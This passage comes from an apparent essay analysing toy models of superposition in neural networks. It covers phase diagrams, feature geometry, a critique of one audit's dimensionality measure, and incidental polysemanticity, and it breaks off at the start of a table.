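Elhage and colleagues mapped the same two-feature case by varying the sparsity and varying the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10. At each point they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. They also drew a theoretical map by calculating the losses of three arrangements (dropping the second feature, dropping the first, and representing both in opposite directions) and marking which had the lowest loss.

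Both maps have three regions, one for each arrangement, and the hand calculation gives the same three. When r is greater than 1, the network does better by dropping feature 1, and the condition for sharing becomes p < 4/(5 + 2r). The threshold is therefore highest when the features are equally important, and it falls to 0.16 when either is ten times as important as the other. This means superposition requires more sparsity when the features differ more in importance.

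"Toy Models of Superposition" describes the boundaries as phase changes, meaning sudden changes rather than phase changes in the stricter sense physicists use for infinitely large systems. In the hand calculation, the change is sudden because two loss curves cross. At r = 1 and p = 4/7, dropping and sharing have the same loss, about 0.109, but the best weight for feature 2 jumps from 0 to −1.

These comparisons cover only a few fixed arrangements, but training can settle on any weights and biases. In a comment that Elhage and colleagues published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind calculated the exact loss for every pair of weights, leaving out the biases. He found that when the features are dense and both important, the best weights are both about 0.71 (1/√2) and have the same sign, so the network stores the sum of the features and cannot recover them separately. McGrath called this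 the "confused feature" regime. Elhage and colleagues replied that they had not realised this could be a solution without correlated features. McGrath also found that the best weights change smoothly in some places, which explains why the map from trained networks is blurry near the point where the three regions meet.

The linear formula helps explain McGrath's result. The squares of his two weights add up to 1, and both weights are positive, so the ReLU has no negative values to remove and the network behaves as if it were linear. When the features are equally important, the loss is p/3 − p²/4, the same as when a network with biases drops a feature. Without biases, dropping a feature would give a loss of p/3, so in McGrath's version confusing the features gives a lower loss.

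For equal importance, Gerraty (2023), in *Exact Phase Transitions in TMS*, located the switch from same-sign to opposite weights at S ≈ 0.418, or a density of about 0.582. Fixing the opposite weights at 1 and −1 would have given a density of exactly 4/7, which is slightly lower. His best weights are a little larger in magnitude, which reduces the shortfall when both features are active. A small positive bias would reduce the loss from sharing further, since the outputs in that arrangement are sometimes too low and never too high. The simple calculation therefore slightly understates the range of densities over which sharing has the lower loss.

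The result also depends on how the network is trained. *Superposition, Phase Diagrams, and Regularization*, an online essay, redraws the map with a penalty on large weights, a common addition to training. Sharing uses two weights where dropping uses one, so the penalty counts against sharing. In the hand calculation with p = 0.1 and r = 1, a penalty of more than about 0.0275 per unit of squared weight cancels the whole advantage of sharing. As the penalty in the essay rises, networks switch to storing one feature or none. The essay's maps from theory and from trained networks are close but don't match perfectly.

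Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research reproduced the original maps and found that changing the activation function also made them look quite different. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) describes a different small network with a narrower region of superposition. With six features and three neurons, the 2022 superposition network kept a feature in superposition even when it was orders of magnitude more important than any other, while the alternative network did not. The presence of a superposition region seems fairly robust across these variations, but its size and shape seem to change.

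### The same sweep with ten thousand features

A two-feature calculation could easily mislead researchers about large networks. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the 2022 network with 10,000 equally important features, about 50 of which were active in a typical input, and varied the number of hidden dimensions. Narrow networks stored some features and gave the others weights close to zero, even though nothing in the data distinguished the two groups. Wider networks stored more features, until at a critical width they stored all of them. The networks stored more features than they had dimensions throughout, so they were in superposition both below and above the critical width.

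The fraction of features stored rose continuously to 1 in these networks. The two-feature map showed a jump instead, but the results are compatible because a single feature can go from dropped to stored in one step while the total across thousands of features rises gradually.

Guo and colleagues explain the critical width by comparing the loss from leaving a feature out with the loss from storing it. The loss from leaving it out is four times p/3 − p²/4, because their active features range from 0 to 2 instead of from 0 to 1. The approximate loss from storing it grows with p², apart from a logarithmic factor, and falls as the network gets wider. This is the same comparison between p and p² at a much larger scale, except that width now also affects the result. The critical width is proportional to E log(n/E), where n is the total number of features and E is the average number active. For 50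 active features out of 10,000, the expression is about 265, which gives the right order of magnitude but not the exact width.

The researchers also made some features more common than others while keeping the average number of active features fixed. The common features were more likely to be stored, and the network needed more dimensions before it stored all of them. Unequal importance had a similar effect in the 2022 runs, where the network dropped the least important features first.

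### What the designers built in

Most of Knuuttila's five characteristics are easy to find in this experiment. The question about storing more features than dimensions determined the design, which is why the hidden layer is too small, the only task is to recover the input, and the features are known in advance. The ReLU is a good example of a representational means that isn't transparent. The authors included this standard component because real networks apply an activation function when they use features to compute something, but the result disappears without it.

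The experiment was also designed with a result in mind. Its designers had seen polysemantic neurons in larger networks, suspected superposition, and looked for a setting in which it might appear. They borrowed the phase diagram from physics and drew on compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Knuuttila doesn't count this kind of opportunism against a model, but it is less surprising that superposition appeared because the designers were looking for a setting that might produce it.

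The main manipulation was varying the sparsity, which is now very easy to repeat. On the interactive web page *Toy Model of Superposition*, a reader can choose n and m, set the density anywhere from 1 down to 0.001, change how quickly importance falls, switch the ReLU on or off, and train the network. If the reader switches off the ReLU and changes nothing else, superposition disappears.

Support for the results is distributed in the way Knuuttila describes. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced parts of the experiment, and Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI reported that this was surprisingly easy. The exact calculations and compressed sensing also support the results from the trained networks. In compressed sensing, the number of measurements needed to recover a sparse signal follows the same formula as the critical width found by Guo and colleagues.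 All of this is evidence about the small network. The replications show that the original result was not a bug, but they are not evidence that language models behave the same way.

The linear network received the same sparse data and stored only as many features as it had dimensions, so it seems unfair to say that the designers got out what they put in by assuming sparse features. Nothing in the data specifies that features should share directions, or that the least important ones should start sharing first. The designers could in principle have derived the two-feature result by algebra, but that would have shown only which weights are best, not whether training, which adjusts weights in small steps from an arbitrary start, would reach them. McGrath's discovery of an arrangement they had overlooked also suggests that people do not see all the consequences even of a network with two weights.

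The assumption of independence is more troublesome, as the two-feature case shows. If two equally important features are never active together, they can share a dimension in opposite directions with no loss. If they are always active together, though with unrelated values, the loss from sharing is p/3 rather than the p²/3 for independent features, and dropping one feature gives a lower loss at every density. Sparsity helps this kind of sharing only by making it rare for both features to be active at once, so it doesn't help when they are always active together.

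Such features can still share a direction and reduce the loss if they point the same way. With both weights at 1/√2, each output is the average of the two values. The loss is p/12, which at p = 0.1 is about 0.008, compared with 0.031 for dropping a feature. No ReLU is needed, because the leak from one feature now helps predict the other. Elhage and colleagues observed this in an experiment with correlated pairs, some of which collapsed into a single combined feature as the data became denser.

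In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the correlations come from real text. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of text, excluding function words, and recorded which ones appeared in each passage. Each word was a feature, so they still knew all the true features, but the words now occurred together as they do in ordinary writing. They then trained the 2022 network to compress these records.

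When hidden dimensions were scarce, or when training penalised large weights, the network gave related words similar directions. "December" then helped the network recover "Christmas", so the interference was partly useful. In a smaller test with twelve correlated features, the ReLU network found the same solution as a linear one when it had fewer than six hidden dimensions, but arranged features in opposite pairs when it had between six and ten. Prieto and colleagues conclude that treating interference only as noise for the ReLU to remove is incomplete for realistic data. In their account, the 2022 mechanism operates alongside this one, and the balance between them depends on the correlations in the data, the network's width and how it is trained.

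The loss is another assumption. In the 2022 model, it penalises the network for reporting a feature that is absent as well as for missing one that is present. The LessWrong post *alternative models of superposition* counts only errors on active features, and reports fitting dozens of features into two dimensions. Its authors spent about 30 hours on the work and say they aren't confident in it. The direction of the result makes sense, though, since a network that isn't penalised for false alarms has much less reason to keep its features apart. How many features fit into a given space depends partly on what the designers chose to penalise.

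### What the authors claimed about real networks

Elhage and colleagues' strongest claim is that a sparse structure in superposition is the "ground truth" for the small network, not just a convenient interpretation after the fact. The claim seems justified, because anyone who knows the features can read from the weights how many the network stores and how much their directions overlap. For a real model, as *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* points out, nobody can measure superposition exactly.

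"Toy Models of Superposition" hypothesizes that networks in practical use are, in some sense, noisily simulating much larger, sparser networks. Such a simulation has to compute with features as well as store them, so the researchers trained another small network to output the absolute values of 100 inputs using 40 neurons. When the inputs were dense, each neuron handled one feature. As the inputs became sparser, some neurons took on several features while others still had only one, and at a density of 0.001 every neuron was highly polysemantic. The experiment showed that a network can perform at least one simple computation in superposition.

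The authors noticed that the networks at intermediate sparsity resembled larger ones. Researchers had found layers in vision networks where most neurons responded to a single feature and a few were mixed. In language models, many neurons look interpretable when they are strongly active but respond to other things at lower activation levels. The small network had neurons with one large weight and several small ones, which would behave the same way. The authors call the resemblance "only suggestive".

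They also mention neurons near the input of language models, which in their experience are often extremely polysemantic. They suggest that these neurons may distinguish different uses of the same string of letters, such as "die" in English and in German. Each use would be a very sparse feature, so the small network would lead us to expect many of these features to share neurons. But they proposed this explanation after seeing the polysemantic neurons, and they did not measure how often the proposed features occur. They had also built the small network to account for polysemantic neurons. The agreement would be stronger evidence if they had predicted an observation that nobody had yet made.

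"Toy Models of Superposition" says that superposition itself, and the mixture of single-feature and polysemantic neurons, will probably generalise to real networks. It expresses much less confidence about the geometric arrangements of features and how these develop during training. It lists as open questions how realistic its networks are and how anyone could assess this.

"Toy Models of Superposition" also leaves open whether researchers can estimate how sparse and how important a real network's features are. The maps from the small network show what to expect at a given sparsity and importance, but in 2022 nobody knew where a language model would fall on them.

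## Geometric arrangements and an unplanned result

Two features can share one dimension in only a few ways, but hundreds of features can share dozens of dimensions in many more. To see which arrangements a network would learn, Elhage and colleagues trained the same network with 400 features and 30 hidden dimensions, gave every feature the same importance, and varied the sparsity. Because no feature mattered more than another, any pattern in the weights had to come from fitting 400 features into 30 dimensions.

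"Toy Models of Superposition" first estimates the average number of dimensions the network uses per stored feature. The length of a feature's column in W shows whether the network has stored it, so the sum of all the squared weights roughly counts the stored features. Dividing the network's 30 dimensions by this sum gives the average. It fell as the features became sparser, but stayed nearly flat at 1 and at 1/2 over a range of sparsities before falling again. At 1/2, the network had stored 60 features in 30 dimensions. The weights showed that these features came in opposite pairs, so the network had repeated the arrangement of two features on one line 30 times.

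### One feature's share of a dimension

An average can hide a lot of variation, so Elhage and colleagues defined a measure for single features. The dimensionality of feature i is

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j(Ŵ_i·W_j)²

The numerator is the squared length of the feature's column. In the denominator, Ŵ_i is the same column rescaled to length 1, and the sum measures how strongly all features, including i itself, lie along that direction. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and a dropped feature scores 0.

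If all the columns have length 1, each term in the sum is the squared cosine of the angle between two features. In an opposite pair the angle is 180 degrees and the cosine is −1. In an equilateral triangle the angles are 120 degrees and the cosines are −1/2. In a regular pentagon each feature has two neighbours at 72 degrees (cosine 0.31) and two more distant features at 144 degrees (cosine −0.81). The dimensionalities are therefore

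Opposite pair: 1 / (1 + 1) = 1/2

Triangle: 1 / (1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3

Pentagon: 1 / (1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655) = 1/2.5 = 2/5

In each case the answer is the number of dimensions divided by the number of features sharing them.

When the researchers plotted D_i for every feature at every sparsity, the points clustered on a few horizontal lines. Besides the lines at 1/2, 2/3 and 2/5, one lay at 3/4, where four features form a tetrahedron in three dimensions, and another at 3/8, where eight features form a square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees). Dropped features lay on the line at 0.

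### Why the features form polygons

Because the ReLU removes negative interference, only positive overlaps matter much when features are very sparse. Opposite pairs, triangles and tetrahedra have no positive overlaps, because all their angles are wider than 90 degrees. At most 2m directions can fit into m dimensions without any two overlapping positively, so the limit for 30 dimensions is 60, which opposite pairs reach. Storing a 61st feature would create positive interference, which is probably why the network arranges features in pairs over such a wide range of sparsities.

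Neighbouring features in a pentagon overlap positively. A slightly negative bias offsets this overlap but also reduces the real signals, so the weight vectors are longer to compensate.

Elhage and colleagues connected the shapes to the Thomson problem of how electric charges that repel one another settle on the surface of a sphere. If a fixed number of features have length 1, the biases are zero and only one feature is active at a time, minimising the loss becomes a version of this problem. The tetrahedron and the square antiprism are both known solutions. For five charges on an ordinary sphere, the solution is a triangular bipyramid, with three charges around the equator and one at each pole. Five features in three dimensions would have an average share of 3/5, but the plot has points at 2/3 and 1/2 rather than a line at 3/5. This is because the equator is a triangle, the poles are an opposite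 pair, and the two groups are at right angles, so they do not interfere. The shares still add up to three dimensions (3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/2).

The same decomposition may explain how two- and three-dimensional shapes appear in a 30-dimensional space. The network seems to divide the space into small subspaces at right angles to one another, so each feature can interfere with only a few others.

The network's designers did not specify these shapes. They supplied random numbers, a squared error and a ReLU, and the loss has no term for angles. But they also made the features independent, equally common and equally important, and interchangeable features make a symmetrical arrangement much more likely. The researchers tested this by disturbing the symmetry. Five features in two dimensions, each active on one input in twenty, formed a regular pentagon. The other features moved away from one that was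 made more common and closer to it when it was made rarer, until at a certain point the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs and the network dropped the rare feature. The dimensionalities add up to 2 both before the collapse (5 × 2/5) and after it (4 × 1/2).

Elhage and colleagues wrote that some of this structure seems "too elegant to be true", and thought there was a good chance it was at least partly specific to their network. Redwood Research reproduced the sticky curve from this experiment, and Wu and Mossing at OpenAI reproduced a plot like the one for single features. The replications reassured Elhage and colleagues, because some of the findings had surprised them. Two members of the group, Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, added that the shapes often become cleaner when more features compete for space and when training lasts longer.

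Other small networks do not form the same shapes. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* calls the same measure "capacity" and proves that the features' total share cannot exceed the number of dimensions. When the total reaches that limit, the features must fall into separate blocks that do not interfere with one another. Small blocks correspond to the polygons and polyhedra of 2022, while large blocks are less orderly. The network in that paper squares its hidden values instead of using a ReLU, and its features always formed one large block. The sharing of dimensions therefore seems to be more general than the particular shapes.

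The shapes also take time to form. Elhage and colleagues tracked the dimensionality of each feature during a training run that ended with every feature in an opposite pair. Some features jumped suddenly between values or swapped places, and the loss dropped when they did. Stopping the run early would have given a different arrangement.

### Varying the number of features

In the 2022 experiment, the researchers varied the sparsity and kept the number of features fixed. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, varied both. Bal, an independent researcher in Algiers, mainly wanted to test sparse autoencoders, but first rebuilt the 2022 network from scratch and checked how it behaved. The networks had 20 hidden dimensions and 20, 40, 80 or 160 equally important features, so the ratio of features to dimensions was 1, 2, 4 or 8. Bal trained each network three times at each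 of seven sparsity levels from 0 to 0.99, using a different random starting point each time.

A feature with a dimensionality above 0.9 counted as dedicated, meaning that it had a dimension to itself. Features between 0.1 and 0.9 counted as superposed, and those below 0.1 as possibly dropped.

The networks with a ratio of 1 were a control. Twenty features fit into 20 dimensions at right angles, so a fully trained network should give each feature its own dimension at every sparsity. In the first sweep, however, about 8 per cent of the features counted as superposed at a sparsity of 0.95, and about 82 per cent at 0.99. Bal suspected that the networks were undertrained, because a feature that is active on one input in a hundred appears in few examples, so its weights improve slowly. With 8,000 training steps instead of 1,500, every feature had its own dimension.

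At the higher ratios the percentage of features that counted as dedicated was as follows.

| Sparsity | Ratio 2 | Ratio 4 | Ratio 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 26 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 51 | 47 |
| 0.8 and above | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sharing has begun by a sparsity of 0.3 at ratio 2, and begins somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6 at ratios 4 and 8. In these results, networks with more features per dimension need more sparsity before superposition dominates. Bal recognises this in discussing the results, although the caption states the opposite.

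The entries of 100 per cent are stranger. If the dimensionalities of all features add up to at most 20, no more than 22 features can score above 0.9, yet all 160 supposedly did at ratio 8 and zero sparsity.

The formula probably explains this. Bal's paper prints the measure as ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j(W_i·W_j)², without rescaling W_i to length 1 in the denominator. The 2022 value is this number multiplied by the squared length of W_i, so the two measures agree only for features of length 1. Bal also describes an automated test in which a feature with almost no weight scores exactly 1. The printed formula gives this score, whereas the 2022 formula gives almost 0, so the program probably uses the printed version too.

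When features are equally important and always active, nothing distinguishes them, and Elhage and colleagues note that the network then stores arbitrary directions. It can do about equally well by keeping any 20-dimensional subspace of the data, which preserves part of every feature but mixes it with the others. WᵀW is then a projection, meaning that multiplying it by itself leaves it unchanged, so Σ_j(W_i·W_j)² equals ‖W_i‖². The printed formula therefore gives every feature a score of exactly 1, while the 2022 formula gives an average of 20/160 at ratio 8. So the 100 per cent entries probably describe networks in which hardly any feature had a dimension to itself. The table is still informative about when sparsity starts to change the solution, but it is a poor guide to how many features had their own dimension before that.

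### 160 features in 20 dimensions

Bal had not planned for the result from the most extreme combination, with 160 features and a sparsity of 0.99. Every feature had a dimensionality of about 0.08, which is below 0.1, so the rule alone would have classified all 160 as dropped. But Bal had also built in a check on the squared length of each column, which is close to 0 for a dropped feature and 1 for a feature with its own dimension. The average was about 1.40. Bal concluded that the network had stored every feature in a symmetrical arrangement where each overlaps slightly with many others, and called this "diffuse sharing". The paper presents it as a third regime, alongside dedicated dimensions and opposite pairs, and leaves open whether anyone had described it before.

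The loss supports the claim that the network had stored the features. At a density of 0.01, dropping one feature adds about 0.0033 to the loss, so dropping all 160 would give a loss of 0.53. Storing 40 features in opposite pairs and dropping the other 120 would give about 0.40. Bal's networks reached 0.136, so they had learned a much better arrangement than pairs.

It is less clear that the low score marks a separate regime. On the 2022 measure, 160 features in 20 dimensions can't have an average dimensionality above 20/160 = 0.125, however well the network arranges them. The cut-off of 0.1 is only just below this ceiling, so even slightly imperfect packing can make stored features look like dropped ones. The printed formula lowers the ceiling further. If every feature has a squared length of 1.40, the average can't exceed 0.125/1.40, or about 0.09, so it must fall below the cut-off. Multiplying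 Bal's 0.08 by 1.40 gives a 2022 value of about 0.11, which the same rule would have classified as ordinary superposition.

The same kind of arrangement could occur with 80 features without attracting attention, because the ceiling there is 0.25. The main difference at 160 features may have been that the score crossed a threshold Bal had set.

Bal is right to advise looking at the lengths as well, perhaps for a stronger reason than the one in the paper. At ratio 8, the 2022 measure would average about 0.125 when the features are always active and about 0.11 when they are very sparse. These averages are close, even though the network blends the features together in the dense case and recovers them fairly well in the sparse one. The squared lengths, about 0.125 and 1.40, separate the two cases easily. Elhage and colleagues also saw lengths above 1 in the pentagon, where the network used longer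 weights and a negative bias to suppress positive interference.

A more direct check would be to measure how well the network reconstructs each feature. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, count features as superposed only if their directions overlap and a single decoder of a stated type recovers each of them to a stated accuracy. They measure accuracy by the share of a feature's variance that the decoder explains. In Bal's extreme case, a loss of 0.136 out of a possible 0.53 means that the network explained about 74 per cent of the variance on average. Whether that counts as representing the features depends on the accuracy required, but it is plainly different from dropping them.

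The audit is a single preprint by one author, with three runs for each combination, and nobody appears to have repeated it. The closest independent evidence comes from Guo and colleagues, whose wide networks stored all 10,000 equally important features with nearly equal lengths and biases. They describe superposition in two ways. With few dimensions and few active features, the exact geometry of a few directions matters, and polygons appear. When both numbers are large, the directions behave almost like random ones, and only the typical size of their overlaps matters. They estimate that a network starts to store everything at a width of E log(n/E), where n is the number of features and E is the average number active. For Bal's extreme case this is about 7, well below the 20 dimensions available, which suggests that the network should have stored every feature. The estimate is only a rough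 guide here, because the formula assumes many active features and Bal's inputs had fewer than two on average. Guo and colleagues also attribute the picture of many nearly right-angled directions to work from 2025, so diffuse sharing was probably not a new discovery.

### What the mathematics proves

A trained network shows which arrangement one training process reached, but not how good an arrangement could be. To address this, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) prove limits on the loss in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*. Their network is almost the same as the 2022 one, with a few changes to make the proofs manageable: the features are equally important, their values are symmetric around zero, there is no bias, and an odd power such as t³ or t⁵ replaces the ReLU.

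They ask how much a network can reduce the squared error compared with always answering zero. A linear network, or one that keeps its features at right angles, can reduce it by at most the order of pm, where p is the density and m is the number of hidden dimensions. A network that uses superposition with the activation t^k can reduce it by at most the order of pm^k, and some choice of weights reaches that order if the density is below about 1/m^k and there are more than m^k features. With ten dimensions and t^3, superposition can improve the reduction by a factor of roughly 100 when features are active less than once in a thousand inputs. The proofs leave out constant factors and apply only once m is large enough, so this example gives only a rough scale.

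Raising a small number to a power makes it much smaller. An unwanted overlap of 0.3 becomes 0.027 when cubed, while a signal of 1 stays at 1. The cube suppresses weak interference much as the ReLU removes negative interference, so the network can use many directions that are nearly at right angles. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner prove that the improvement is possible by explicitly constructing m^k such directions with the algebra of finite fields.

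Their results confirm two of the main observations from 2022 in a slightly different network: superposition doesn't help a linear network at any sparsity, and it helps a nonlinear one a great deal when features are very sparse. They also prove that for dense features whose values follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, no arrangement beats right angles by more than a constant factor, which is consistent with the 2022 work. At intermediate densities, there is a gap between their upper and lower bounds, and their numerical experiments leave the question open.

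The proofs do not cover polygons, plateaus or the 2022 phase diagram. The upper limit for dense features doesn't depend on the form of the activation function, so it also holds for ReLU, but the other limits for nonlinear networks apply only to odd powers. All of the proofs concern the best possible weights, not the weights that training finds, and Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner doubt that training would reach anything as intricate as their own construction. The evidence for the shapes still consists of the trained networks and the partial link to the Thomson problem.

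### Learning from a surprise

Knuuttila holds that people learn from a model by building and manipulating it. A researcher who adjusts the sparsity in a toy network and sees a pentagon is an especially clear example. Elhage and colleagues knew every rule they had put into the network but didn't know that it would produce square antiprisms. They learned how the shapes depend on sparsity in this network. This would be hard to explain if people could learn from a model only what it accurately depicts, since nobody knew whether features in a language model form antiprisms, and the researchers themselves doubted it.

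But surprise alone doesn't show that a researcher has learned about the network. Two surprises in Bal's audit looked alike in the results because features landed in an unexpected category both times. The sharing at ratio 1 happened because training stopped too soon, and it disappeared with more steps. The apparent loss of all 160 features came from the measuring rule, and it was corrected by looking at the lengths, which more training would not have done.

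These corrections were themselves manipulations or measurements of the artifact, which supports Knuuttila, but they also relied on knowledge from outside the sweep. Bal recognised the error at ratio 1 only because, by simple geometry, 20 features fit into 20 dimensions, so there was a right answer to compare with. At ratio 8 there was no known right answer, and the ceiling of 0.125 comes from a proof. This is close to what Knuuttila means by distributed justification, though mathematics plays a larger part than the emphasis on manipulation might suggest.

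Researchers could easily test whether diffuse sharing is more than a product of the cut-off. They could recalculate the dimensionalities of Bal's trained networks with the 2022 formula, or train networks at ratios between 4 and 8 and see whether anything besides the label changes. Under the 2022 formula, features that share the space evenly have a dimensionality of at most 1 divided by the ratio. Above a ratio of 10, this maximum is below the cut-off, so these features count as possibly dropped however well the network recovers them.

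## The same polysemantic neurons from a different cause

The online essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* quotes Elhage and colleagues, who called agreement with observations of polysemantic neurons their "best validation". The essay criticizes many researchers and grantmakers for treating polysemanticity and superposition as the same thing. If a network with enough neurons to give each feature its own can also develop polysemantic neurons, such neurons are weaker evidence for superposition than they seem.

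In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte et al. describe such a network. They first presented it in a preliminary 2023 report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, which gives the mechanism in detail.

### A network with room to spare

The network resembles the one from 2022, except that it has no biases and has at least as many hidden neurons (m) as features (n), so every feature could have its own neuron. Each training input contains exactly one active feature, with the value 1.

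The loss has an extra term, which adds up the absolute values of the hidden activations and multiplies the sum by a small constant λ. Since only one feature is active at a time, the hidden activations are simply that feature's column of weights, Wᵢ. With Wₖᵢ for the weight between neuron k and feature i, the loss is

L = Σᵢ [(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² + λ Σₖ |Wₖᵢ|]

The first term penalises the network for recovering a feature too weakly or too strongly, and the second penalises positive interference. Neither changes if we rotate all the columns together, so only the third term favours columns that lie along a single neuron. For example, a column with weights 1 and 0 has a sum of 1, but rotating it by 45 degrees gives two weights of 0.71, which sum to 1.41.

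### How two features end up on one neuron

Training starts from small random weights, so each feature is connected weakly to every neuron, and by chance slightly more strongly to one than to the others. The first term of the loss makes each weight grow at a rate proportional to its size, (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)|Wₖᵢ|, while the penalty shrinks every nonzero weight at the same rate λ. A weight therefore grows only if it is larger than

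θ = λ / (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)

Suppose λ is 0.001 and a feature still has 100 weights of about 0.1. The two pressures roughly balance when 1 − ‖Wᵢ‖² is 0.01. Weights above a threshold of 0.1 then grow, and those below it shrink. When only 25 weights are left, their typical size and the threshold have both risen to 0.2. This continues until one weight is left, usually the one that was largest at the start.

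Two unrelated features, such as dogs and airplanes, may both have their largest starting weight on the same neuron. If the weights have the same sign, the features interfere positively, and one or both weights soon fall to zero. If they have opposite signs, the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it. Nothing then pushes the features onto separate neurons, so the neuron ends up representing both.

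For any pair of features, the chance that their largest weights fall on the same neuron is 1/m, and the chance that these weights have opposite signs is 1/2. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of shared neurons is about

n(n − 1)/2 × 1/(2m) ≈ n²/(4m)

With 256 features and 256 neurons, this formula gives about 64 shared neurons. If the network stores every feature, another 64 neurons must be unused. The expected number of shared neurons falls to 4 with 4,096 neurons, and to 1 with about 16,000. *Incidental polysemanticity* reports that the number of shared neurons followed this formula fairly closely in trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons.

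This network ends up with the familiar arrangement of two features on one line, with weights of about 1 and −1. In the 2022 network, sharing reduced the loss because there was no room to represent the second feature separately. Here, the two features are never active together, so a shared neuron and two separate neurons give exactly the same loss. The starting weights therefore determine which arrangement training reaches.

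A reader of the report objected that the result probably depends heavily on features never occurring together. If they sometimes did, sharing would increase the loss, and the reader expected much less sharing, perhaps none. The authors agreed that the assumption matters but thought it fairly realistic, because most unrelated features rarely occur together. They did not test it. The earlier calculation for two independent features suggests that the pressure to separate might be weak, since sharing a line adds an error of only about 0.00003 when each feature is active on one input in a hundred. The penalty also makes separation harder, because a feature can move to another neuron only by growing a new weight from near zero, and the penalty pushes such weights back down.

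### The comparison with Tobin

Lecomte et al. reproduce polysemantic neurons in a system that lacks their supposed cause, as Tobin did with Friedman's timing evidence. In both cases, the pattern alone no longer supports the favoured cause. If a neuron responds to both dogs and airplanes, we can't conclude from that alone that the layer has more features than neurons.

More detailed patterns may not distinguish the two explanations either. Superposition predicts the larger share of polysemantic neurons in the later layers of a vision network, where features are plausibly rarer. But if the reader's objection is right, the rival explanation predicts the same thing, because rarer features occur together less often, so there is less pressure to separate them.

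Lecomte et al. claim less than Tobin in one respect. They describe the two explanations as compatible, and a real network could have some neurons of each kind, whereas money played no part in Tobin's ultra-Keynesian economy. Their evidence is stronger than his because they have a working example, as the builders of the repressilator did.

None of this shows which cause operates in a language model. The argument is weakest where it relies on the penalty on activations, which, as *Incidental polysemanticity* acknowledges, developers do not commonly use. The paper suggests that activation functions or layer normalisation (a standard step that rescales activations) might also concentrate features on single neurons, but leaves this for later work. The workshop version adds random noise in the neurons as a second trigger, so the result doesn't depend on the penalty alone.

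Some neurons may also look polysemantic because they detect a single word with several meanings. For example, a neuron might respond to "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about money. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that earlier studies did not check whether inputs that activate the same neuron but involve different concepts share a word form.

### Measurements that could separate the causes

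Shi and colleagues write that polysemantic responses alone don't show what causes the mixing. In their view, researchers can show that a layer of width m holds more than m features by recovering more than m features from it, but a list of neuron labels isn't enough. The incidental network could not pass this test when n is at most m, however many of its neurons were shared. Counting features is much harder in a language model, because its true features are unknown.

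Researchers could also retrain the network at different widths. In a toy network with a fixed set of n features, the shortage of neurons ends when the number of neurons, m, reaches n, but incidental sharing falls only in proportion to 1/m. Doubling the width of a network that already has enough neurons would therefore halve the number of shared neurons. The test is less clear for a language model, because a wider model may learn more features and run short of neurons again.

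*Incidental polysemanticity* also suggests a repair. Researchers could duplicate a shared neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies, add a little noise to the incoming weights and continue training, hoping that each copy takes over one feature. Even if this worked, it would be a poor test of the cause, because adding a neuron would also help if the network had too few. The report leaves open whether anyone can distinguish the two causes from a trained network alone.

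In more recent work on real language models, *Signal in the Noise* used sparse autoencoders to find pairs of features with unrelated meanings that interfere with each other in two small models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small. Some of these patterns appeared in both models, and interventions based on the shared patterns also worked reliably on other models. Chance differences in starting weights are unlikely to explain why separately trained models have the same pairings. But the shared pairings don't favour a shortage of room as the cause either, since the features in the simplest 2022 networks were interchangeable and chance could decide which ones were paired. Shared pairings suggest that something in the training data matters, such as which features tend to occur together.

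### The best arrangement and the one training reaches

Starting weights also matter when a network has fewer dimensions than features. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) studied the 2022 network with six features, two hidden dimensions and exactly one active feature per input. They derived an exact formula for the loss and proved that several regular polygons are critical points, where the loss is flat to first order and training tends to slow down. A regular hexagon that stores all six features has a loss of 0.0482, while a regular pentagon that drops one feature has a loss of 0.0687, or 0.0618 if the bias supplies the dropped feature's average value of 1/12.

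They then compared two ways of learning. Ordinary training follows a path from one set of weights to the next. Bayesian learning instead assigns a probability to every possible set of weights, given N training examples. It gives the most probability to arrangements with a low value of approximately

N·L + κ log N

where L is the suitably scaled loss and κ measures the arrangement's complexity. There is also a constant for each arrangement. The pentagon has a κ of 7 and the hexagon 8.5, because the hexagon has to fix two more weights and one more bias, each of which adds a half. When N is small, the pentagon's simplicity can outweigh its higher loss. The formula predicted a switch to the hexagon at about 600 examples, and when Chen and colleagues sampled weights from the Bayesian distribution, they saw it between 600 and 700.

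In ordinary training, the loss stayed on plateaus that matched the critical points and then dropped suddenly. Runs that started near a four-sided arrangement sometimes moved to the pentagon and then improved its bias, but Chen and colleagues never saw one move from the pentagon to the hexagon. These runs used 1,000 examples, enough for the Bayesian calculation to favour the hexagon. A run that stayed at the improved pentagon had a loss 28 per cent higher than the hexagon's. They think the move to the hexagon may be possible but very unlikely at any given step. They propose that a Bayesian switch underlies every sudden change in training, but they don't claim that training makes every Bayesian switch.

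Neubauer and Assis reproduced this work and extended it to less sparse data. They trained 200 networks from each of two starting points at each of ten sparsity levels from 0.426 to 1, for a total of 4,000 runs. Every input had at least one active feature. One starting point was the best hexagon for very sparse data, and the other was a four-sided arrangement with random noise. The lowest-loss arrangements they report changed with the sparsity.

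| Sparsity | Lowest-loss arrangement |
|---|---|
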